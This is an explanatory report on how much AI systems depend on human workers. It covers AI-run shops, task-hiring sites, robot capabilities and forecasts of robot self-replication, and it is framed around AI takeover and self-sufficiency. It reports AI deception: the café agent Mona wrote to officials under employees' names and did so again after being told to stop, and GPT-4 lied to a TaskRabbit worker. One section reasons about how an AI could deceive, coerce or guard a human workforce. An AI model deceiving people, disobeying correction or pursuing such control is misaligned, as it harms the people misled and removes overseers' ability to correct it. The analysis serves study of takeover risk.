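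SFist (2026) reported that Luna got the shop ready for opening day but scheduled nobody to work. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, says Luna later approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It also says employees arrived late 27 times and Luna told them not to worry. One employee told the Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

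Another clerk served the shop better by not following every instruction from Luna. He sometimes ignored requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that he told IEEE Spectrum he almost felt he was running the store himself.

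In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon Labs had to tell it to look up the policy and reconsider the worker's case. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay.

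The shop has lost money, though reports differ on how much. Entrepreneur put the loss at $62,000 after four months, while SFGate reported about a month later that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar problems. Its AI manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the café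 had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink by May, but that less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone toward setting up the café.

Better models may fix many of these mistakes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. But Anthropic tested an AI-run shop with Andon Labs and found that newer models and better tools made it more successful. The experiments are too small to show how an AI would manage a power plant, but they do show that some people will take orders from an AI, at least when a human employer guarantees their wages and they can quit.

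### Hiring strangers by the task

An AI agent can also hire someone for a single errand. The website RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in early 2026, lets agents search for people by location, skill and price, send them instructions and pay them in cryptocurrency. Most people on the site asked for $25 to $70 an hour, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026). One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes this offer and says the site is probably a gimmick.

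The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that soon after its launch, RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though having a profile doesn't mean someone has completed a job. Qazinform reported that some tasks attracted several applicants and still went undone, and that people, rather than AI agents, often seemed to be setting up the tasks. The site suggests that an AI with money could easily find someone to collect a parcel. People who can repair a cooling pump or a lithography machine are much harder to find, and they usually have jobs already.

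### How AI direction might raise output tenfold

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI direction of human workers to be the first stage of a much larger industrial expansion. They work at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, and call their paper a rough research note. In the first stage, AI does most mental work better than people, but robots can't yet replace manual workers. Workers carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones so an AI can follow what they do and advise them as they work. The AI also uses the recordings to redesign production, and it coordinates large projects as conditions change. Robots take over the physical work in later stages.

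Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | In two studies of mostly manual jobs, the best workers produced 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3 | Studies of firms suggest that top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
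| More manual workers | 2 | A guess at how many people would move from mental to manual work |

The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round down to about 10.

The estimate for workers assumes individual output follows a bell curve. In one of the studies, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 20 percent more than average, so a worker three standard deviations above it would produce 60 percent more. An AI that could raise everyone somewhat above that level would roughly double output per worker.

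The estimate for organizations looks weakest. It is the largest of the three, and better management explains only part of the difference between firms. Some firms have newer machines or better locations, which an AI could not give to every firm by issuing instructions. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the problem with equipment, so they use a less extreme group of top firms. But top firms probably also employ better workers, so the estimate may count some of the same advantage twice. Using the lowest figure for firms, 1.7, reduces the total from 12 to about 7.

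The estimate for extra workers isn't based on data. It assumes that twice as many people would produce twice as much, but they would also need more tools and materials. A common rule of thumb in economics is that doubling the workforce without adding equipment raises output by only about half. Combining that with the lowest figure for firms gives 2 × 1.7 × 1.5, or about a fivefold gain.

Even the full tenfold gain would not free an AI from human labor. Only the first two gains reduce the number of people needed for a given output, and together they cut it to a sixth. If today's AI systems need 20 million people, they would still need over three million after both gains. The third gain comes from putting more people to work, so an AI that used this stage to expand would depend on a larger manual workforce than before.

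Luna's shop, Andon Market, is still far from this stage. When an SFGate reporter tried to buy a soda there, the clerk was not allowed to sell it to him and told him to pick up a telephone. Luna misheard the brand name and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

### Paid, deceived, coerced and willing workers

Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. Cotra's view that AI systems could control the world before becoming self-sufficient depends on whether enough people would keep doing the physical work.

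Most people who worked under an AI's direction would probably do it for pay, as they do now. But wages are useful only if they buy food, housing and medical care. An AI that relied on paid workers would therefore also have to keep farms, shops and hospitals running, which greatly increases the number of people it needs. It would also need banks and companies that people still trusted.

Some workers might not know they were helping an AI. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked that its camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit that it had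 a vision impairment, to get him to solve a test meant to block bots. A researcher operated the website for GPT-4.

Deceiving one person for one errand is much easier than deceiving a whole workforce for years. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of discovering the truth and convincing others, independent of everyone else. The chance that *n* workers keep the secret for a year, without knowing it, is:

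(1 − 0.0001)^*n*

If each worker independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing an AI's secret, the chance that nobody reveals it is about 90 percent with 1,000 workers, 37 percent with 10,000, and about one in 22,000 with 100,000. Real workers also talk to each other, so the secret could come out sooner. The AI would then have to give people another reason to stay.

Coercion requires more guards as the number of sites grows. Guarding 100,000 sites around the clock would take 500,000 people, at five per site. Those guards would have to be loyal, or the AI would need more people to watch them. Cameras could reduce the number, because the devices that let an AI advise a worker would also let it notice when someone stopped working. Armed drones could reduce it further. Even with both, the AI couldn't tell whether a technician was working slowly on purpose or had a difficult repair unless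 it understood the job as well as the technician did.

Willing supporters need the least supervision. An AI might win them over with money, status or a cause they believe in. It would still need supporters with the right skills in the right places, since even a thousand programmers could not keep a coal plant running. To stay in power, it would probably rely on a small group of supporters in important positions and a much larger number of people who worked for wages.

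### What refusal did to earlier rulers

Rulers who controlled a country by force have still had trouble getting people to work. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr region to collect coal that Germany owed as war reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, coal deliveries fell sharply, and France brought in its own railway staff. The refusal was effective for months, but it lasted only while the German government could support the strikers. The government did so by printing money, which worsened its runaway inflation, and it gave up the campaign that September.

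Strikes in Iran did more damage. In the autumn of 1978, oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million within weeks. The shah sent soldiers to the oil fields and got some of the production back, but the workers walked out again in December. The shah left the country in January 1979. Mass protests and an unreliable army also helped bring him down, but oil paid for much of his government, and soldiers could not easily do the oil workers' jobs.

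A strike also fails if the ruler can replace the strikers. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to hinder the German occupation. Germany sent several thousand of its own railway staff to run the trains its army needed. Germany also blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people.

Forced labor can produce even complicated machines. At the underground Mittelwerk factory, Germany made concentration camp prisoners build V-2 rockets under German engineers and guards. Some prisoners sabotaged the rockets, and guards hanged many suspected saboteurs. The factory still built more than 5,000 rockets, and about a third of the 60,000 prisoners sent to the camp complex died. Germany could do this only because it had its own engineers to supervise the prisoners. Any ruler that treated workers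 this way would keep losing skills it needed as the workers died.

An AI without robots would have to replace strikers with other people. How much a strike hurt the AI would depend on where it happened. If the people who feed coal into a power plant walked out, the plant could stop within a day. A strike at a chip factory would quickly halt the AI's growth, but its existing chips could run for years, giving it time to train replacements or wait for the strikers to run out of money. The AI might manage without control room operators by issuing the commands itself.

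Workers would also have to organize, which an AI that controlled the phone networks could make difficult. A strike that cut off the power would hurt their own families. These obstacles make a general strike unlikely in the early days of a takeover, particularly if most people were still getting paid. They would do less to stop a few hundred people with rare skills from agreeing to walk out.

### Millions of workers or thousands

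Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't. He first said it would need tens of millions of people, but later in the conversation he was unsure whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

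His doubt about obedience seems right for people forced to follow orders from an earpiece all day, but less convincing for people who mostly keep their present jobs and wages. Warehouse workers already follow instructions from headsets and scanners, and many would not care whether a manager or an AI had written them. An AI would therefore get more cooperation by changing daily life as little as possible.

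Cotra is more interested in a version that would need only thousands of people, alongside millions of robots. She asked Lee about a population of AIs that relied on a thousand people to do unskilled work, with the AIs supplying the expertise through earpieces. A group that small would get little protection from its numbers, and if the work took no skill, the AIs could replace anyone who refused.

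Whether an AI could replace skilled workers with newcomers depends on how well instructions can substitute for skill. An AI could tell a newcomer which valve to close, but much of a technician's tacit knowledge is physical, and instructions through an earpiece might not convey it. If the last few thousand jobs that still needed people were ones that took years to learn, the workers who held them would be very hard to replace and could do great damage by stopping work.

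Lee objects that the AI would not need a thousand people for long. He argues that if it needed so few workers, it could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. This is a good argument for simple tasks, because even an unreliable robot can carry boxes for a week. It is weaker for tasks that robots can't do at all, which are probably the ones people would still be doing by then.

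## General-purpose robots and forecasts of when they replace manual workers

A general-purpose robot can take on a new task with new software instead of new machinery. Many makers give it a roughly human shape so that it fits into workplaces designed for people. In late 2026, these robots can fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes, sort parcels and fit connectors on a production line. No company has shown that one can do the whole job of a maintenance technician, the kind of work AI systems would most need robots for. Forecasts of when robots will be able to do that job differ by decades.

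### Robots at work

CATL, a Chinese battery maker, has put a robot on a production line to fit connectors. According to Kommersant's *IFR* (2026), the robot replaced all the manual work at that step, with an accuracy above 99 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, a robot that fitted one connector every 30 seconds would still make a mistake about every 50 minutes, and somebody would have to notice and fix it.

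Kommersant also reports a claim by Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours (just over eight days) without an operator stepping in. Because several robots shared the work, the claim doesn't show how long any one robot ran before it needed charging or repair.

In an earlier trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots placed sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running, spread over 11 months. They averaged about 72 parts an hour but worked only about five hours per weekday. The forearm failed more often than any other component.

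Longer jobs are harder because errors accumulate. If a repair takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will finish without an error 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). At 95 percent per step, that falls to 36 percent. A robot that could detect and correct its mistakes would succeed more often.

Most factory deployments of humanoid robots are still small trials. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, says carmakers have "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026). Most current uses are specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

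### Shipments and prices

IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimeters) sold for commercial and professional use in 2025. Shipments have grown quickly since then, but estimates vary widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A Chinese industry report claims over 40,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to APP's *China’s humanoid robot industry surges to commanding global lead* (2026).

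Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, the second-largest maker, objects to counting robots on wheels, which its larger rival Agibot sells. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) describes this dispute and gives Counterpoint's breakdown of what the robots do:

| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
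| Research and producing training data | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

On these figures, factories and warehouses received only about 4,000 humanoids in six months. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments. Counterpoint's shares also add up to about 70 percent if commercial use includes shows and visitor guides, so the two estimates may not conflict.

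Some of these robots are already cheap. According to Binder, Unitree charges about $13,500 for the G1, a humanoid the size of a child, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell the adult-sized Optimus for $20,000. But Kommersant cites estimates from April 2025 that humanoids cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, to produce. Prototypes and small production runs probably explain much of the difference.

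### How a robot learns a task

Most robots that handle objects learn by imitation. An operator controls the robot remotely, either by moving a second robot that the first one copies or by using a virtual-reality headset. The operator performs the same activity, lasting 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. A neural network then learns to predict the movements from the images. In a simple version, training adjusts the network's settings *θ* to make the average of this error as small as possible:

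(*a* − *f*(image, instruction; *θ*))²

Here *a* is the movement the operator made and *f* is the network's prediction.

When the robot works by itself, the network receives new images and an instruction such as "fold the towel." The network produces a short series of target positions for the joints, often covering about a second, and simpler software drives the motors to those positions. The robot then takes more images and repeats the process. Developers often start with a network that has already learned from text and pictures on the internet, so it can recognize a towel before it is trained to fold one. They call the result a vision-language-action model.

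Imitation works poorly when a small mistake puts the robot in a situation the operator never demonstrated. Developers can improve the robot's skill through trial and error, letting it vary its movements and reinforcing those that succeed. This is slow and can damage real robots, so developers often use thousands of simulated ones, varying weight and friction so that the skill carries over to the real world. Simulation has worked especially well for walking, because a foot on a floor is much easier to model than fingers inside a shirt sleeve.

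Tesla and Figure want to train their robots on video of people at work instead of relying on remote operators. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do tasks such as folding T-shirts. Video is much easier to collect, but it doesn't record how hard a person squeezes or pushes.

### Brooks's argument about touch

This missing information is central to Rodney Brooks's 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which argues that companies can't train robots to match human dexterity using video alone, however much they collect. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built robots for decades.

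Brooks first looks at why machine learning succeeded in other fields. Speech recognition relied on methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve the parts of a sound listeners need. Image recognition used digital cameras and networks modeled partly on the visual cortex, and language models learned from writing, which already divides language into useful units. People have no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks concludes that robot makers are training on the wrong data.

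Brooks supports this with research on human hands. A hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Current systems mostly learn which movement to make in response to what their sensors detect at that moment, whereas he thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

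Robot hands are also mechanically limited. Most still have two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, or use suction cups. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained by demonstration are precise to within one to three centimeters. That is good enough for folding towels, but far too coarse for replacing a small part inside a chipmaking machine.

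The match experiment is limited evidence about robots, because the woman had learned to light matches with a sense of touch and then suddenly lost that sense, while a robot could learn from the start with different sensors. A reader made this point and suggested infrared, ultrasound and other signals. Brooks replied that he did not object to those solutions and was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough. His argument therefore applies to the training methods that Tesla and Figure have announced, and it leaves open whether robots with better sensors could learn the same skills.

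Another reader pointed out that skeptics had once said language models could never master language without experiencing the things that words describe. The reader added that those models had the whole internet to learn from, and no comparable collection exists for hand movements. Researchers at MIT have tried a richer way to collect data, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.

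Touch matters most when a robot can't see what it is doing. Brooks gives the example of reaching into a bag to find one object among several. Maintenance technicians do something similar when they reach behind a panel for a loose connector, so his objection applies particularly to the jobs that keep power plants and fabs running.

### Skilled work with crude hands

Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery with remotely controlled machines. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine's hardware is good enough for that job, and the remaining problem is control. Cotra also thinks control is more likely than hardware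 to hold robots back.

Some of Binder's examples support him better than others. Many early manipulators for radioactive material had mechanical linkages that let operators feel resistance, and someone with a cable-operated hook can feel the pull of the cable, so these people did not work from vision alone. Surgery is a better example, because surgeons used robots for many years with little or no sense of force and learned to judge pressure by watching tissue stretch. However, they were experts doing a narrow set of tasks with a good view of the patient.

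Factories can also change the work to suit the robot. Binder suggests attaching tools directly to robot arms instead of making robots grip handles designed for people, and Lee suggests giving machines bigger knobs. Brooks himself reports that delivery companies adopted soft packages partly because suction cups could pick them up easily. Redesigning an existing power station is much less practical, especially if an AI has to take it over quickly, but an AI with years to prepare could replace the equipment gradually.

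### Batteries, breakdowns and repairs

Battery life is probably the easiest limit to get around. If a humanoid works for two hours and then needs an hour to recharge, a factory needs three robots to keep two working. Swapping batteries removes most of this downtime, and the Chinese company UBTech demonstrated a robot in 2025 that could change its own battery in about three minutes. A robot fixed to the floor can use a cable. Batteries are a bigger problem for work in remote places, such as repairing power lines.

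Lee is more concerned about durability. A human body can work for decades, while a robot might need repairs after a few days. He says a robot would not make economic sense if an elbow motor wore out after only a week and the robot had to go back to the factory.

Whether a robot is cheaper than a human worker depends on repair costs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labor costing $30 an hour. If the robot lasted 20,000 hours, its purchase price would come to $1.50 an hour. If it also broke down after every 168 hours of work, repairs at $1,000 each would add about $6 an hour, and the robot would still be much cheaper than a worker. Repairs at $5,000 each would add about $30 an hour and eliminate the saving.

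AI would still depend on people if robots needed human technicians to repair them, even if the repairs were cheap. A million robots that each needed two hours of a technician's time per week would require 50,000 full-time technicians. Robot makers publish little about how long their humanoids run between failures, so it is hard to say how close these robots are to working without human repairs.

### When robots might replace people

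Cotra and Lee have given the most direct forecasts of when AI could do without human labor. Other forecasts concern easier milestones:

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | A company profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years away, as of 2025 |
| IFR | Factories adopt humanoids on a mass scale as general helpers | Not in the near or medium term |
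| Cotra | AI becomes self-sufficient | Possibly within five years, and more likely than not within ten |
| Lee | The same | Less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never |

CATL's robot could already contradict Brooks's forecast if it is profitable and if fitting connectors takes the kind of dexterity he means. IFR's doubts are specifically about humanoids. In the same outlook, *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), IFR expects AI to be widely adopted in traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years.

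Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

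Cotra's forecast, published in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, assumes that AI will become much more intelligent while companies automate both software and physical work. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work. Such systems could use human labor to build robots for themselves. Within perhaps a year or two, the robots could run and repair chip factories and gather raw materials, though Cotra says she is very uncertain about this step.

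A year or two looks short, given that TSMC, even with experienced staff, needed three and a half years to open one fab in Arizona. Cotra expects much of the production stack to be heavily automated by the time the most capable AI arrives. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and open to new technology. That description fits AI companies, but it fits the nuclear plants and mines that supply them less well.

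Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all of a person's abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. That doesn't seem unusually slow. Counterpoint expects makers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If they shipped exactly 50,000 and doubled output every year, total shipments would reach about 100 million by the end of 2036 and pass a billion in 2040.

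Some market forecasts are close to that pace. The Straits Times reports that Bank of America expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030, almost doubling every year. Smart Analytics Global's forecast of half a million by 2030 implies growth of about 70 percent a year. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree more about whether today's robots are good enough for that growth to matter than about how fast production can grow. Cotra thinks better AI could make existing robot bodies useful, while Lee thinks the bodies themselves still need to improve. He thinks they might never match people, because some human abilities, such as healing a cut finger, may require a different kind of technology.

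### Driverless taxis and sidewalk robots

Lee's caution comes partly from reporting on robots that worked well but still spread slowly. About six years ago he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and needed no major breakthrough, so he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Lee says Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not common in most places. He suspects that reliability problems, the need for human maintenance and low profit margins held them back.

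Lee's other example is Waymo, which opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. He recalls that about ten years ago its software already handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Even now that the technology works, he expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and get permission to use them.

Sidewalk delivery robots are weak evidence about robots in chip factories, because delivering a lunch earns a company little money, while AI chips are extremely valuable. Driverless taxis also have to share roads with the public, while a factory can fence off its robots. Fences matter for humanoids because full-size walking robots can injure people when they fall. Brooks advises staying at least three meters away from one, and says a robot twice as tall needs at least eight times the energy. Most of that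 danger would disappear in a factory without people. China's fleet of driverless haul trucks nearly quadrupled in one year, which suggests that machines can spread quickly on closed sites.

The comparison with Waymo is stronger when the goal is to replace people completely. A factory can profit from a robot that does 99 percent of a job if a worker does the rest, but a taxi company can't remove the driver until the car can handle almost everything. An AI that wanted to survive without people would have the taxi company's problem in every essential job. Lee's evidence therefore supports expecting a long wait for AI self-sufficiency more than it supports expecting slow growth in the number of robots.

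Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Shipments more than tripled in the year to mid-2026, which is some evidence for Cotra's view. But Lee also wants to see lower costs and easier repairs, and most of the new robots are performing, greeting visitors or producing training data. A similar rise in the number doing maintenance would be much stronger evidence that AI could soon manage without human workers.

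## How fast robots could build more robots

Once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, the time needed to build a robot workforce depends on how fast robots can build more robots. According to two models, the number of robots could double in a year or two. Binder's model also accounts for the slow start, and projects tens of millions of working robots within a few years.

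Davidson and Hadshar call this growth an industrial explosion because they expect it to accelerate. The robot-factory stage would come after a stage in which AI directs human workers. Some factories would assemble robots, others would make the parts, tools and machines for new factories, and robots would do the work in all of them, so no single robot would have to copy itself. So far, robots have multiplied much more slowly, and the most recent doubling of the world's stock took six years.

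Replacing the people AI relies on might not take many robots. A robot running around the clock works more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee. If today's AI systems need 20 million workers, about five million robots could do the same work, provided they could handle every job and were in the right places.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar assume present-day machinery and plenty of cheap AI to control it. Their first estimate compares the value of factories with what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. (The paper prints billions, which can't be right, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of a US economy of roughly $26 trillion. The ratio is the same either way.) If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, doubling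 the stock would take:

$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion per year ≈ 2.1 years

This division assumes that new factories sit idle until the doubling is complete. If each one started producing immediately, growth would compound and the doubling would take about 1.4 years, or about 1.7 years if 8 percent of the stock wore out annually. Davidson and Hadshar make rougher adjustments. They note that the calculation ignores the cost of labor, but think running factories day and night would make up for this. They also think better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, and estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

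The main weakness of this estimate is that it covers only manufacturing. The $5.4 trillion doesn't include the mines, power stations and railways that factories also need.

The second estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would repay that in five months.

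That is too short, because the $100,000 includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. Suppose a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the company must pay for the new factory space in that year, which makes the factory cost per robot ten times as high. For a doubling time of *T* years, the factory cost is 10/*T* times as high. If the factory normally accounts for $20,000 of a robot's cost, the robot pays for itself and its share of the new factory when:

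240,000 × *T* = 80,000 + 20,000 × 10/*T*

This gives a doubling time of about 1.1 years. If the factory accounted for the whole $100,000, it would be two years. Davidson and Hadshar reach one to two years by similar reasoning. They then lower this to about a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

They rightly trust this method less than the first. It values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. It also assumes that a robot's earnings can always buy more machinery, but machine tools have to be built before anyone can buy them. They conclude that in the real world the first doublings would probably take "a few years," rather than months or decades. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times of high demand.

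### How falling costs would speed growth

Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. If robots and the machines that build them cost half as much, the same output would buy twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production had to double in the past before costs halved. It took about three doublings for the economy as a whole and between two and ten for energy industries. They guess it would take one to five for robots.

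The table shows what this would mean for an AI that started with 100,000 capable robots. The first doubling takes one year. Six doublings would give the AI 6.4 million robots, enough to replace the 20 million workers.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time for six doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 6 years |
| 5 | 4.4 years |
| 3 | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

If the first doubling took two years, all of these times would be twice as long.

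Energy would limit the number of robots only once it was very large. About 200 million gigawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, and Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of it could power 100 trillion robots that each used as much energy as a human body. They think the number of robots could be doubling in days or weeks before it got that high, but say growth would be slower if factories or infrastructure didn't get cheaper as quickly as robots.

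### Binder's model of the whole economy

Binder's method covers the mines and power stations that the factory estimate leaves out. It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry already has.

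An economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Suppose a steelworks supplies a machine factory, and robots count as machines. Out of every 100 machines, 40 work in the steelworks and 60 in the factory. They produce 80 new machines a year, while 10 wear out, so the economy gains 70 machines for every 100 it has. If it keeps the same split as it grows, the number of machines doubles in:

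ln 2 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year

Other splits are slower. With 70 machines in the steelworks and 30 in the factory, the factory could build only 40 machines a year, and surplus steel would pile up. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the best mix, and the fastest growth it allows, for any number of industries. In Binder's version, the economy reinvests everything it makes, so that:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

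Here *x* lists each industry's output. *A* describes the goods each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *B* the buildings and equipment it needs. The maximum growth rate is the value of *g* at which some mix of outputs satisfies the equation.

Binder applied this to 2017 US data covering 402 industries, assuming that robots and AI did all the work but production methods stayed the same. He found that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If the economy reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double about every 20 months. Today's economy can't do this because new factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

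*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts in which Binder sets out his method, includes similar calculations for 18 industrial countries, with comparable results. It also finds that the cost of robots hardly matters. If robots and their computing were free, US output would double in about 1.1 years, compared with 1.2 at his central estimate of their cost. If they cost ten times that estimate, doubling would take just over two years. Most of the investment goes into ordinary machinery, metals and construction, so the acceleration Davidson and Hadshar describe would require steelworks and power plants, not just robots, to get cheaper.

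### The first four years

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition, using a simpler model with 71 industries and keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts low. Electricity takes longest because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment.

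Binder expects electricity to take about four years to double, and about two more to double again. The first doubling depends on how much of its output the economy invests and how long new buildings and equipment take to enter service. These figures assume that factories run for as many hours as they could in an emergency:

| Share of output invested | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
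|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Investing more than about 70 percent would barely help, because growth would then depend on how quickly the few industries that make machinery could expand.

In this projection, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Twenty million robots could do the work of more than 80 million people, far more than the 20 million workers AI might need. But the projection assumes new factories start work immediately, so construction delays would probably add a year or more.

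Binder assumes a robot draws about one kilowatt, so 20 million robots would need 20 gigawatts, or about 4 percent of average US electricity output. An AI therefore would not have to wait for electricity output to double before replacing its human workers. Doubling matters much more if the AI is to keep growing.

### Whether AI can already run the robots

Both models start from the point when AI can control robots well enough to replace people, so they leave out the time needed to get there, which could be the longest part of the wait. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, similarly treats control as a problem that better algorithms and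 larger AI systems would solve. It compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person."

Better algorithms can't improve the robots' bodies, though. If Lee is right that the bodies still need decades of work, the wait would be decades long even if the number of robots could then double every year. None of the other assumptions seems likely to add as much delay, although AI would also depend on people until someone automated the last few tasks.

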